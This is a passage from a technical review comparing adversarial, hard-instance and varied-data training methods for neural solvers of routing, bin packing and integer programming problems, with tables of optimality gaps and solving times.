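| Explosion, 200 cities | 2.587% | 2.33% | 2.688% | 1.718% | 1.672% |

The estimates are crude, since ordinary models might differ from one another more or less than adversarially trained copies do. On uniform maps of any size, neither HAC nor CNF clearly beats what three ordinary models would probably achieve, and at 100 cities both may be slightly worse. On rotation and explosion maps, their advantage is too large to explain by the use of three models alone. On 100-city rotation maps, HAC's gap is a little over half the estimate, and CNF's gap is about the same as HAC's.

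Comparing vanilla training and HAC with three copies each avoids the estimate. Both used the same solver and the same time at test, and the gap on rotation was 0.508% for vanilla training and 0.204% for HAC. The difference must come from how the two methods train. HAC keeps clean maps in the mixture and weights maps by hardness. No experiment separates the effects of these two choices, but the clean maps are the more likely cause because the weights start out nearly equal in this implementation.

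CNF does only slightly better than HAC on the unseen layouts, with a gap of 0.193% against 0.204% on rotation. Its advantage is larger under attack, where its gap is about a third smaller than HAC's.

The benchmark results do not settle this question. Zhou and colleagues ran their solvers on TSPLIB and CVRPLIB instances with between 100 and 1,002 locations and report that CNF did well on most of them. But the published tables do not include the number of models used for each method, so a reader cannot tell how much of an improvement comes from more attempts.

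### Is the solver simply too small?

If the trade-off comes mainly from insufficient model capacity, as Zhou and colleagues believe, a larger solver should lose less on clean instances.

Their main evidence comes from vanilla training with one, three, five, seven and nine models, in which adding models partly relieved the trade-off. But a group's reported gap cannot rise as models are added, even if capacity has no effect, because the best of nine tours is never longer than the best of three of them. Nine vanilla models also did worse than CNF with three, so adding models alone was a poor way to relieve the trade-off.

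Zhou and colleagues report a better test in an appendix. They applied vanilla adversarial training to a single larger POMO with 18 encoder layers and 3.64 million parameters, compared with about 1 million in the standard version. The larger model's gap was about 0.335% on clean maps and about 0.406% on adversarial maps. The standard model's gap was 0.365% on clean maps and 0.390% on the fixed set of adversarial maps. More than tripling the parameters therefore barely changed the results, which counts against the capacity explanation, at least at this scale. The test isn't conclusive, because the appendix gives no clean gap for the larger model before adversarial training, so we can't tell how much the training worsened its performance on clean maps.

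The three-copy results support the same conclusion. Vanilla training and CNF had equal capacity, but CNF did better on both clean and attacked maps. Three copies were therefore evidently enough to do better on both than vanilla training did. A simpler explanation is that the solver partly forgets what it learned about clean maps, because vanilla training shows it only altered maps for millions of instances. This would also explain why vanilla models do better under attack than on clean maps.

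Capacity may still limit a single small model. Zhou and colleagues examined CNF's copies separately and found that one was strongest on clean maps and another on adversarial maps. The group avoids the trade-off partly because its copies specialise, so its results do not show that any single copy avoids it. The obvious missing experiment is to train one standard POMO on a mixture of clean and adversarial maps. The main comparisons include HAC only with three copies.

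### What the defence costs in computation

Training on 100-city maps took 32 hours for three vanilla copies, 85 for CNF and about 94 for TRS. To check whether the extra hours alone explained CNF's lead, Zhou and colleagues gave vanilla training roughly the same time as CNF. This helped only slightly. Vanilla training reached 0.246% on clean maps and 0.278% on the fixed adversarial maps, compared with CNF's 0.118% and 0.236%. Most of CNF's extra training time goes into the global attacks. The router, which has only about 50,000 parameters, adds much less.

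At test time, each of the three-copy methods took 0.3 minutes for 1,000 maps on one graphics processor, compared with 0.1 minutes for a single POMO. Running the copies on separate processors can bring the time back down.

One alternative is to use search to improve on the network's suggestions. DIMES, a solver that predicts which edges belong to a good tour, had a gap of 14.65% on clean maps and 19.29% on attacked ones with greedy decoding. Refining its tours with Monte Carlo tree search reduced the gaps to 0.05% and 0.19%, both lower than CNF's, and took 2.5 minutes for 1,000 maps. Zhou and colleagues consider the comparison somewhat unfair, because the search can find good tours with almost no guidance from a network and because such searches have to be designed for each problem. Neither objection matters much to someone who only wants short TSP tours.

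### Setting the balance with a weight

CNF and HAC influence the balance between ordinary and hard instances indirectly, through the training mixture. In *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, Pan, Chen and Lin (2023) let the user set this balance with a number in the objective.

In online 3D bin packing, boxes arrive on a conveyor belt and the solver must place each one before it can handle those behind it. The score is utilisation, the percentage of the bin's volume that the boxes fill. Utilisation depends heavily on the order of arrival, so Pan and colleagues attack the solver by changing only the order. A second network, the attacker, chooses one of the next few boxes and moves it to the front, and its reward is the opposite of the solver's. Every altered sequence could have arrived by chance. Giving the attacker more boxes to choose from makes it stronger,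 but also lets it favour small boxes, which are harder to pack well. They therefore limit the choice to at most 20 boxes.

Their method, Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning (AR2L), aims to find the packing policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$U_{\text{ordinary}}(\pi) + \alpha \, U_{\text{attacked}}(\pi), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 .$$

Here $U$ is average utilisation, and "attacked" refers to the best attacker against $\pi$. Dividing the objective by $1+\alpha$ gives the average utilisation of a warehouse in which a share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the sequences come from the attacker. This share is 50% when $\alpha = 1$ and 23% when $\alpha = 0.3$.

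AR2L does not optimise this sum directly. It trains a third network, the mixer, which also reorders the boxes but has the same reward as the packer. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = -U + D(\text{mixer} \,\|\, \text{natural order}) + \alpha \, D(\text{mixer} \,\|\, \text{attacker}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalties hold the mixer between the natural order and the attacker's order, and a larger $\alpha$ pulls it towards the attacker. Training repeats three steps: improve the attacker, adjust the mixer, then train the packer on the mixer's sequences. The packer therefore practises on sequences of intermediate difficulty and seldom faces the full attack.

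Pan and colleagues justify the mixer with a lower bound on the weighted objective. The bound includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. For bin packing they set $\gamma$ to 1, which makes the factor infinite. The theorem therefore motivates the design but guarantees nothing about it, so the support for AR2L comes from the experiments.

These tests used 3,000 sequences of 150 boxes. The baseline was PCT, a learned packer with ordinary training. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the same packer only on attacked sequences, much as vanilla adversarial training does. Each table cell gives utilisation first on ordinary sequences, then on sequences attacked by an attacker trained against that packer.

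| Boxes the attacker sees | PCT | RARL | AR2L, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.2% / 64.9% | 74.6% / 66.7% | 77.4% / 66.5% |
| 10 | 76.4% / 55.7% | 74.3% / 63.3% | 76.0% / 63.8% |
| 15 | 76.8% / 48.6% | 73.2% / 58.7% | 76.6% / 58.5% |
| 20 | 77.0% / 41.9% | 72.0% / 58.7% | 76.1% / 58.5% |

RARL performs much better under attack but worse on ordinary sequences, the same pattern Zhou and colleagues found in routing. The drop on ordinary sequences grows from 1.6 points with the weakest attacker to 5 points with the strongest. AR2L keeps nearly all of RARL's protection and loses less than a point on ordinary sequences. Zuzic and colleagues found a similar result for advertising slots, where mixing in a small share of adversarial data brought most of the benefit.

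With the strongest attacker, AR2L beats PCT on average once about 5% of sequences are as difficult as the attacked ones. The threshold for RARL is about 23%. A warehouse operator who expects few difficult sequences could therefore still have a reason to choose AR2L, but RARL would make sense only if such sequences were common.

Adjusting the weight $\alpha$ trades ordinary performance against performance under attack, though imprecisely. Against the strongest attacker, raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1 increased utilisation under attack from 52.7% to 58.5% and lowered ordinary utilisation from 76.7% to 76.1%. With a view of 10 boxes, ordinary utilisation peaked at 77.6% with $\alpha = 0.5$, higher than PCT's 76.4%, and fell to 76.0% at $\alpha = 1$. Sampling error over 3,000 sequences is only about 0.1 points, but Pan and colleagues report the spread across sequences, not across repeated training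 runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation in training.

They attribute the pattern to how far the attacked sequences are from ordinary ones. An attacker with access to 5 boxes can change the order only a little, and training on its sequences improves ordinary packing too. An attacker with access to 20 can produce sequences that would almost never occur naturally, and a packer that trains on too many of them becomes overcautious. Geisler and colleagues had the same problem with SAT formulas and had to weaken the attack before training on its results worked. Zhou and colleagues allowed large movements of the cities, with step sizes of up to 100, whereas the original HAC experiments mostly used 5. This may partly explain why vanilla training worsened POMO's performance so much.

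## Is it hardness or variety that helps on unseen distributions?

HAC makes a map harder for the solver and less uniform, and training on the altered map could improve results on unseen layouts for either reason. If hardness helps, the solver's own errors are the best guide to new training data, but if the benefit comes from variety, a broad mixture of layouts might work as well without any attack. The evidence mostly favours variety, although focusing on the harder layouts within a varied mixture seems to help further.

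### How far HAC moves from uniform maps

HAC's single gradient step leaves its training maps fairly close to uniform. Li and colleagues found a mean shift of about 0.077 per coordinate but a median of only 0.023, so most cities hardly move and a few move a long way.

The solver's failures fit this explanation. Li and colleagues examined the four TSPLib50 maps where a HAC-trained solver had its largest gaps. All four have wide empty areas between groups of cities, and the solver's tours often cross themselves. A crossing is an elementary mistake, because reconnecting the two edges to remove it always shortens a tour in the plane.

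The Diagonal layout was designed to separate the effect of empty space from that of clustering. It places all the cities along one diagonal of the square, forming a single cluster and leaving most of the map empty. The HAC-trained solver had an average gap of 3.90% on Diagonal, about twice its 1.82% on TSPLib50, so empty space can widen the gap by itself. On Gaussian mixtures, which have several separate clusters, the gap was 9.10%.

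### Training on maps from a generative model

Li and colleagues' method, COGS (Combinatorial Optimization with Generative Sampling), gives HAC more varied maps to start from. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates these maps. Its encoder network compresses a map into a short list of numbers, and its decoder network rebuilds a map from such a list. Training also pushes these lists towards a standard normal distribution, so decoding random normal numbers produces new maps.

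Li and colleagues trained the VAE on a layout they designed, in which the cities form uniform clusters of varying size. If every cluster contains one city, the map is uniform. The training maps look either clustered or uniform, but the decoder also produces maps in between, with some tight clusters and some scattered regions. In each epoch, COGS decodes a new set of maps, applies one HAC step to them, and trains the solver with HAC's weighting.

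Li and colleagues used the same set-up as in their rerun of HAC, with five training runs for each version and 10,000 test maps of 50 cities for each layout. They chose TSPLib50 over TSPLIB because HAC's gap on TSPLIB correlated with the number of cities at 0.907. Size alone would therefore account for about 82% of the variation, making the effect of layout hard to see.

| Test maps | HAC | COGS |
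|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 9.10% | 5.70% |
| Diagonal | 3.90% | 2.97% |
| TSPLib50, all maps | 1.82% | 1.83% |
| TSPLib50, worst 1% | 11.1% | 8.7% |
| TSPLib50, worst 0.5% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| TSPLib50, worst 0.1% | 18.7% | 13.7% |

HAC and COGS have the same average gap on TSPLib50 because most of its maps are easy for both, and COGS does better on the rare maps where solvers fail badly. Such failures also explain part of COGS's advantage on Gaussian mixtures, where the average gap on the worst 1% of maps was 220% with HAC and 70% with COGS. Those 100 or so maps account for about 1.5 of the 3.4 percentage points by which COGS improved the overall average.

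### What remains when HAC is removed

COGS combines varied maps with hard ones, so its lead over HAC does not show how much hardness contributes. Li and colleagues tested each component's contribution by removing one at a time. The table gives gaps on the worst TSPLib50 maps.

| Training maps | Worst 1% | Worst 0.5% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with HAC | 11.1% | 13.4% | 18.7% |
| Hand-designed clusters, with HAC | 9.4% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
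| VAE maps, without HAC | 9.2% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| VAE maps, with HAC (COGS) | 8.7% | 9.9% | 13.7% |

HAC makes little difference when the maps come from the VAE. It slightly lowered the gap on the worst 1% and 0.5%, and on the worst 0.1% the solver did better without it, though the error bars overlap. With uniform maps, by contrast, HAC cut the gap on the worst 0.5% by about 20 points. The simplest explanation is that much of this benefit came from making the maps less uniform. VAE maps are even less uniform, and without HAC they gave better results than uniform maps with HAC at all three cutoffs.

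Removing the VAE worsened all three results, but starting HAC from the hand-designed clusters was enough to close about two thirds of its gap to COGS on the worst 0.5%. Li and colleagues did not test those clusters alone, without HAC or the VAE. That option would take the least computation and might perform nearly as well.

Hardness also influenced COGS indirectly, because Li and colleagues used the failures they had seen in the HAC-trained solver to decide what variety to add, and designed their clusters to address them. Some of those failures were on TSPLib50, so TSPLib50 is a less independent test than it appears, even though none of its maps were in the training data.

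### HAC with a mixed starting set

*Learning Generalizable Models for Vehicle Routing Problems via Knowledge Distillation* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2022) provides a second comparison, run to obtain baselines for the paper's own method. They trained the Attention Model with and without HAC, starting from either uniform maps or a mixture of uniform maps, clustered maps, and maps with half their cities in a cluster. The table gives average gaps over seven test layouts, four of which are not in the mixture.

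| Solver | Uniform data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Model, 50 cities | 1.02% | 1.06% |
| Attention Model with HAC, 50 cities | 3.00% | 0.78% |
| Attention Model, 100 cities | 3.58% | 3.40% |
| Attention Model with HAC, 100 cities | 7.78% | 3.70% |

The two high figures are suspicious, so they may not show that HAC is harmful on uniform data and needs a varied starting set. On uniform 50-city maps, the HAC solver trained on uniform data produced tours averaging 5.81 in length, nearly the same as the 5.80 that Zhang and colleagues measured before any training on hard maps. The other Attention Models in the comparison averaged 5.72 or 5.73, using 1,280 sampled tours per map. The HAC solver may have started from a weaker model or used fewer samples, so the drop from 3.00% to 0.78% probably overstates the value of variety.

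In the right-hand column, which is more reliable, HAC has a small and inconsistent effect. It reduced the gap from 1.06% to 0.78% at 50 cities but raised it from 3.40% to 3.70% at 100.

The benefit of mixed data also depended on the solver. Training on mixed data hardly changed the Attention Model's results, but it cut POMO's average gap at 100 cities from 0.61% to 0.29%, without any attack or weighting.

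### Giving more weight to the worst group

If variety is the main ingredient, a natural next step is to decide how much of each layout to include. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Solve Routing Problems via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let the training process adjust these shares. They divide the training instances into groups by layout and minimise the loss of the worst group:

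$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}\, \ell(x;\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1 .$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and $q_g$ its weight. This has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but the adversary can only change the weights of existing groups and cannot create instances. Training alternates between updating the solver with the weights fixed and updating the weights, in outline by

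$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h \, e^{\eta \ell_h}} .$$

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 8 and 9. With $\eta = 0.1$, one update changes the weights to about 0.48 and 0.52. If the losses stay the same for 20 updates, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88. A group therefore has to remain difficult for some time before it dominates training.

For POMO, the loss is the expected tour length, which is a poor measure of difficulty because it is higher for groups with long tours, even if the solver handles them well. The weights can therefore shift towards a group that doesn't require more training.

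For each of five minority layouts, Jiang and colleagues trained on 100,000 uniform maps and 10,000 maps with that layout. At 100 cities, the minority maps always had longer optimal tours than the uniform ones. But for two of the layouts, expansion and cluster, POMO's gap was smaller on the minority maps than on the whole test set, so POMO did worse on the uniform maps. Their full method combines group weights with a convolutional network that describes each city's neighbourhood. Averaged over the five minority layouts at 100 cities, POMO's gap was 3.5%. The network alone reduced it to 3.1%, the group weights alone to 1.7%, and both together to 1.4%.

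This is evidence that hardness helps, or at least that weighting does, because all four versions trained on the same maps. It is less informative about unseen layouts, since the test maps came from the same two groups as the training maps. The baseline was also weak, with an average gap of about 2.5% over all the test maps, whereas an ordinary POMO reaches 0.14% on uniform maps of this size.

The benchmark test has the same weakness. On 30 instances from TSPLIB and CVRPLIB, the full method had an average gap of 8.08%, compared with 17.57% for POMO trained on the same data. But on one map, kroA100, this POMO's tour was 38,452 long, 81% above the optimum of 21,282. The group-weighted solver's tour was 24,623, while the POMO that Bi and colleagues trained on mixed layouts found one of 21,285. One possible reason for the longer tours is that the training set had only 150,000 maps, whereas POMO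 can be trained on 200 million in normal training. Group weights evidently helped an undertrained solver, but the results do not show how much they would help a well-trained one.

### Learning from a teacher for each layout

Bi and colleagues worried that training on a mixture would favour the layouts that are easiest to learn. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Distribution Knowledge Distillation (AMDKD), trains a separate teacher solver on each of the three layouts in the mixture. A smaller student network then learns from one teacher at a time. The student builds its own tours, and its loss gives equal weight to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities for each next move and the student's.

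AMDKD picks the next teacher by hardness. It measures the student's gap on fixed validation maps of each layout and turns the gaps into probabilities with a softmax, which HAC also uses for its weights. The teacher for the layout with the largest gap is the most likely to be picked.

The table shows average gaps for POMO's network on the four unseen layouts, with 100 cities or customers. "Small" networks use 64 numbers to describe each city, and standard ones use 128.

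| Solver | TSP | CVRP |
|---|---|---|
| Small POMO, mixed data | 0.59% | 1.50% |
| Small AMDKD student | 0.41% | 1.21% |
| Standard POMO, mixed data | 0.28% | 1.21% |

Distillation clearly improves a network of the same size. But where the standard network is practical to use, training it on mixed data gives better TSP results than the distilled student, and equally good CVRP results. The standard POMO also did better on 20 TSPLIB maps, with a gap of 0.92% against the student's 1.18%. The student did better on 21 CVRPLIB instances, with a gap of 5.77% against 8.05%.

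Bi and colleagues also compare these solvers with a POMO trained only on uniform maps, which has a gap of 29.73% on a smaller set of TSPLIB maps. This POMO's tour lengths are identical to those Jiang and colleagues published, so the comparison uses their weak baseline and makes mixed training look far more effective than it is.

Choosing the hardest layout helped AMDKD only slightly. On 50-customer CVRP instances, its gap rose from 0.90% to 0.94% when the three layouts were equally likely to be chosen, and to 1.06% without the teachers' guidance. Choosing the hardest might help more with a larger and more uneven collection of layouts than with only three.

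### Preparing a solver to adapt

Meta-learning instead trains a solver that can adjust to a new layout after seeing a few examples. Manchanda, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization Heuristics*, chose it because they doubted that one fixed model could handle everything. In their tests, an Attention Model trained on uniform 40-city maps had a gap of 32% on maps with three clusters, and one trained on the clustered maps had a gap of 26% on uniform ones. Replacing easy maps with hard ones can therefore shift the weakness to other maps.

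They used an algorithm called Reptile. It picks one type of instance, takes $K$ ordinary training steps on it to get from parameters $\theta$ to $\theta_i$, and then moves the shared parameters part of the way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon(\theta_i - \theta) .$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the solver first specialises in each type and later settles on parameters that suit them all. If $K = 1$ and the steps are plain gradient steps, $\theta_i - \theta$ is a multiple of the gradient on that type, and Reptile reduces to training on a mixture. Manchanda and colleagues used 50 steps.

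The solver was trained on maps with one, two or five clusters and tested on maps with eight. Ordinary mixed training gave a gap of 6.20%, and Reptile gave 2.16%. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 3,000 eight-cluster maps, which took only a few minutes, the gaps fell to 4.60% and 1.70%. An Attention Model trained for 24 hours on eight-cluster maps alone had a gap of 1.83%.

These results suggest that variety is of little use without a suitable training method, but a later study with a stronger solver suggests otherwise. In *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained POMO on 341 types of instance, one for each combination of 31 sizes between 50 and 200 and 11 layouts. Their version of meta-learning takes one practice step on a type of instance, then adjusts the starting parameters to improve the result after that step. At first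 it computes how the practice step depends on the starting parameters, which takes a lot of computation, and later it switches to an approximation.

POMO was trained on the same number of instances from the same 341 types, so the last two columns below differ only in the training method. None of these solvers was fine-tuned on the test layouts.

| Test instances | POMO, 100 uniform points | POMO, varied data | Meta-learning, varied data |
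|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 200 cities, rotation | 2.66% | 2.13% | 2.14% |
| TSP, 200 cities, explosion | 2.35% | 1.85% | 1.86% |
| TSP, 300 cities, seven clusters | 16.04% | 3.46% | 2.75% |
| CVRP, 200 customers, rotation | 5.74% | 3.32% | 2.88% |
| CVRP, 300 customers, uniform | 12.32% | 5.74% | 4.10% |

Varied data accounts for most of the improvement in every row, and for all of it on the two unseen TSP layouts. Some of this comes from varied sizes, because the first solver was trained only on 100-point instances. Reptile did slightly worse than plain mixed training on those two layouts. Its large advantage in the earlier study may therefore have depended on the Attention Model, which also gained little from mixed data in the tests by Bi and colleagues.

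Meta-learning helps more on larger instances and on the CVRP. On CVRP instances with 1,000 customers and the rotation layout, it reduced the gap from 22.4% to 14.7%, which is still far above LKH3's 2.5%.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues also tested a scheduler that gradually increases the size of the training instances and, at each size, favours layouts on which the solver has a large gap. On clustered CVRP instances with 200 customers, adding the scheduler to POMO cut the gap from 3.12% to 2.67%, and meta-learning brought no further improvement. Because the scheduler changes both size and hardness, this result does not isolate the effect of either.

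A shorter TSP experiment comes closer to isolating hardness because it varies only how strongly the scheduler favours difficult layouts. As in HAC, a lower temperature favours them more strongly.

| Temperature | 300 cities, uniform | 500 cities, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.07% | 10.80% |
| 1 | 4.26% | 9.29% |
| 0.2 | 4.13% | 9.18% |

Concentrating on difficult layouts helped in both tests, and most of the gain came from the first reduction in temperature. Every setting had access to the same 11 layouts, so this is some of the best evidence that hardness helps beyond variety alone. But the evidence is about whole layouts, while HAC searches for hard individual maps, which may be less useful if they are all close to uniform.

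### Newer work on what the training data should contain

Ba and colleagues think that adding diverse layouts may already bring substantial gains. They also note that nobody yet systematically understands how the training distribution affects performance or how to choose representative layouts. Three recent studies take different approaches to improving performance.

*MixRoute* (2026) argues that a well-designed method trained on a single distribution can generalise much better than researchers had assumed. This challenges the assumption behind group weighting, distillation and meta-learning that a solver needs several training distributions to handle unfamiliar layouts. If this is right, variety may have helped in earlier studies partly by compensating for weaknesses in the solver or its training.

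*Learning with Foresight* (2026) is consistent with this. It trains the solver to predict several stops ahead, a method called multi-node lookahead prediction, instead of adding hard instances. The method improved on LEHD, an existing learned solver, on rotation and explosion layouts with 500 and 1,000 locations, and improved overall results on TSPLIB and CVRPLIB.

Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, instead make the training data more specific. They generate one large map and draw every training and test instance from its locations, much as a delivery firm might serve different addresses in the same city each day. The gap between learned solvers and specialised conventional ones narrowed under these conditions. Since the test instances are new selections from a familiar map, this approach avoids the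 problem of unseen layouts and would be of little help to a firm that moves to another city.

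## Do the results hold for problems other than single-objective routing?

Most of the evidence concerns solvers that look for the shortest route or set of routes. Researchers have also trained on hard instances in routing with several objectives, in integer programming, and in the control of wireless and data networks. In each case the solvers did better on unfamiliar instances and usually no worse on familiar ones. The studies differ on which instances count as hard and on whether training must always include ordinary ones.

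### Routing with several objectives

A delivery firm may want to reduce both distance and travel time, and the best tour for one may be poor for the other. A solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The objective values of all such solutions form the Pareto front. The learned solvers that Liu, Wu and colleagues tested approximate the front one point at a time. The user supplies a preference, which is a list of weights that sum to one, such as 0.7 for distance and 0.3 for time. The solver then minimises a weighted combination of the objectives. Repeating this for about a hundred preferences gives an approximate front.

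Hypervolume measures how much of a fixed region of possible costs the front dominates. Suppose both costs can range from 0 to 10, and a solver finds solutions with costs (2, 6) and (5, 3). The first dominates an area of 8 × 4, the second an area of 5 × 7, and the overlap is 5 × 4, so together they dominate 47. Larger is better, so the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{HV_{\text{reference}} - HV_{\text{solver}}}{HV_{\text{reference}}} \times 100\% .$$

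For routing, the reference runs the heuristic LKH once for each preference. The gap can be negative because LKH may miss the best solution, but it could also be negative with an exact method, because some useful solutions are not the cheapest under any weighting. In the example, a third solution with costs (4, 5) is never the cheapest, yet neither of the other two dominates it. Adding it raises the hypervolume to 48, for a gap of −2.1% against the first two alone. A solver could find it by accident, by missing the best solution for one preference. A negative gap therefore means that the solver found a better front than the reference's, but no front can be better than the true optimum.

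For each preference, the attack starts from uniform instances and takes three gradient steps that make the solver do worse at that preference. For two-objective problems, 101 preferences with 100 instances each give 10,100 hard instances, which the solver trains on together with 10,000 clean ones per epoch. The experimental settings suggest a fixed pool of hard instances, but the published algorithm repeats the attack in every epoch, so the pool may have changed along with the solver's weaknesses.

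The defence also searches for difficult preferences. For each batch, it makes small random changes to the preference, runs the solver with each version, and trains on the one with the worst score. The score is the largest weighted distance from an ideal point that combines the best value of each objective. This is an imperfect measure of failure, because a solution can come close to the ideal when nearly all the weight is on one objective, such as distance, but no solution can when the weights are balanced. The rule may therefore favour balanced preferences that the solver already handles well.

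Liu, Wu and colleagues tested the defence on clustered instances. CNH and PMOCO each use a single network that takes the preference as an input. In the knapsack problem, the solver picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

| Problem | Solver | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, two objectives, 100 cities | CNH | 0.85% | −0.09% |
| TSP, two objectives, 100 cities | PMOCO | 1.40% | 0.06% |
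| TSP, three objectives, 100 cities | CNH | 2.13% | 0.80% |
| CVRP, two objectives, 100 customers | CNH | 1.67% | −2.01% |
| Knapsack, two objectives, largest size | CNH | 1.47% | 0.60% |

On larger clean maps, PMOCO's gap fell from 1.69% to 0.81% at 150 cities, but only from 2.29% to 2.17% at 200. CNH kept more of its improvement at 200 cities, where its gap fell from 2.21% to 1.54%.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the hard instances. The undefended solvers are the pretrained models, while the defended ones were trained for 200 more epochs of about 20,000 instances each (roughly 4 million in total). Liu, Wu and colleagues do not report results for a solver given the same extra training on clean instances alone. Longer training could explain part of the gain, particularly on the larger clean maps.

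### Unfamiliar layouts that were not hard

The same study also tested undefended solvers on instances drawn from log-normal, beta and gamma distributions. These differ from the uniform training data but seldom raised the gap.

| Solver and problem | Clean | Log-normal | Beta | Gamma | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMOCO, TSP, 100 cities | 3.34% | 1.92% | 2.33% | 0.84% | 3.23% |
| EMNH, CVRP, 50 customers | 2.93% | 1.05% | 1.51% | 2.68% | 4.73% |
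| CNH, CVRP, 100 customers | 0.62% | 0.41% | 0.62% | 1.00% | 3.99% |
| PMOCO, knapsack, 100 items | −3.22% | −6.49% | −3.21% | −2.11% | 7.09% |

Part of this may be due to the measure. If costs range from 0 to 1 and the best solution costs 0.2 on both objectives, a solver whose costs are 10% higher has a hypervolume gap of 4.9%. If the best solution costs 0.05 on both, the same error gives a gap of only 1.0%. On 100-city maps, LKH's hypervolume was 0.68 for clean instances and 0.91 for log-normal ones, so the log-normal column probably understates the errors.

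The beta layout is a fairer test, because LKH's hypervolume there was 0.72, close to the clean value. PMOCO's gap still fell from 3.34% to 2.33%. An unfamiliar layout can evidently be easier than a familiar one, so a solver that does well on it has not necessarily learned to generalise. The attack also did not always find harder instances, since PMOCO's gap was slightly smaller on attacked TSP maps than on clean ones.

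### Branching rules inside exact solvers

Integer programming covers many scheduling and planning problems. An integer programme minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The standard exact method, branch and bound, first solves the problem without that restriction. If the solution gives one of those variables the value 2.6, the method splits the problem into one part where the variable is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. It continues splitting and discards any part that cannot contain a better solution than the best one found.

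Several variables usually have fractional values at once, and a branching rule chooses which one to split on. A poor choice leaves the final answer correct but can greatly increase the number of subproblems the solver must examine. A rule that does badly on an unfamiliar instance therefore makes the solver slow, whereas a routing solver that does badly produces a long tour.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Generalization for Exact Combinatorial Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation*, studied learned branching rules. Their main baseline is a graph neural network that imitates strong branching, a rule that chooses good splits but is slow because it estimates the effect of every candidate. Their system, AdaSolver, adds a second network, the augmentation policy, which removes about 1% of an instance's variables, constraints or links between the two. AdaSolver then runs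 strong branching on the altered instance to get the choices to imitate, so it does not need the label-preserving changes that Geisler and colleagues designed for SAT.

In outline, the augmentation policy's reward for turning instance $G$ into $\tilde G$ is

$$r = F(\tilde G) - F(G) - \beta \, c(G, \tilde G),$$

where $F$ is the branching network's average error in imitating strong branching, $c$ measures how far the altered instance is from the original, and $\beta$ is a small constant. Hardness here is the rise in imitation error, which is only indirectly related to solving time. Altered instances with no valid solution receive an infinite penalty. A third network, the discriminator, rejects altered instances that look too different from the originals.

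The tests covered set covering, combinatorial auctions, facility location and the maximum independent set problem. AdaSolver was 35% faster on average than SCIP, an open-source exact solver, with its own branching rule, and 25% faster than the learned baseline. These averages combine ten test sets, four of which have instances of the training size. Separating them by size shows a smaller advantage on unfamiliar instances:

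| Test instances | Less time than SCIP's rule | Less time than the learned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training size | 47% | 31% |
| Two to four times larger | 27% | 20% |
| All ten test sets | 35% | 25% |

On even larger instances, most runs reached the 15-minute limit, so Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how quickly each solver closed the gap between its best solution and the best proven bound. By this measure, AdaSolver was about 10% better than the learned baseline.

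AdaSolver solved instances of the training size faster than the baseline, whereas vanilla adversarial training in routing made solvers worse on clean instances. AdaSolver was faster even though it ended with a higher imitation error, the measure used in training, on validation instances of that size. Copying strong branching less exactly evidently did not harm the search as a whole.

AdaSolver also helped when data were scarce, which is common in integer programming because firms may be unwilling to release many instances. Trained on 100 instances instead of 10,000, it was 36% faster than the learned baseline trained on the same 100. On set-covering instances of the training size, it took 7.35 seconds, compared with 9.25 for the baseline trained on all 10,000. On instances twice as large, however, it took 238 seconds and the fully trained baseline took 96, so the 100 altered instances made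 up for the missing data only at the training size.

The evidence from real-world problems is weaker. On 20 test instances from a public collection, with a three-hour limit, AdaSolver finished with a smaller average gap between solution and bound (0.92) than the learned baseline (1.10) or SCIP's rule (1.92). But SCIP's rule did better by more than four to one on the printed figures for closing that gap over time, possibly because of a misprint.

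### Does an adversary beat random changes to the instances?

Liu, Wang and colleagues replaced the augmentation policy with random removals to separate the effect of hardness from that of variety. They tried ten settings for each test set and reported the best, which favours the random version. The table gives solving times in seconds.

| Test instances | No alteration | Random removals | AdaSolver |
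|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering, training size | 9.25 | 6.13 | 6.28 |
| Set covering, twice as large | 95.6 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| Facility location, training size | 51.6 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Facility location, twice as large | 235 | 140 | 147 |
| Independent set, training size | 11.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Independent set, twice as large | 254 | 329 | 210 |

At the training size, random removals account for the whole improvement, which agrees with the routing experiments in which varied maps gave most of the benefit without an attack. The adversary is more useful on larger instances. For facility location, AdaSolver overtook random removals only at four times the training size, where it took about 1% less time. At six times, it was about 30% better at closing the gap between the solution and the bound.

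The adversary's advantage also depends on training time. On auctions three times the training size, the version with random removals took 465 seconds to solve an instance and AdaSolver took 178. When the random version trained for as long as AdaSolver, its solving time fell to 194 seconds, cutting AdaSolver's lead to 8%. At the two smaller auction sizes, the lead at equal training time was 16% to 18%. AdaSolver takes roughly twice as long to train as the unaltered baseline, mainly because strong branching has to run on the altered instances.

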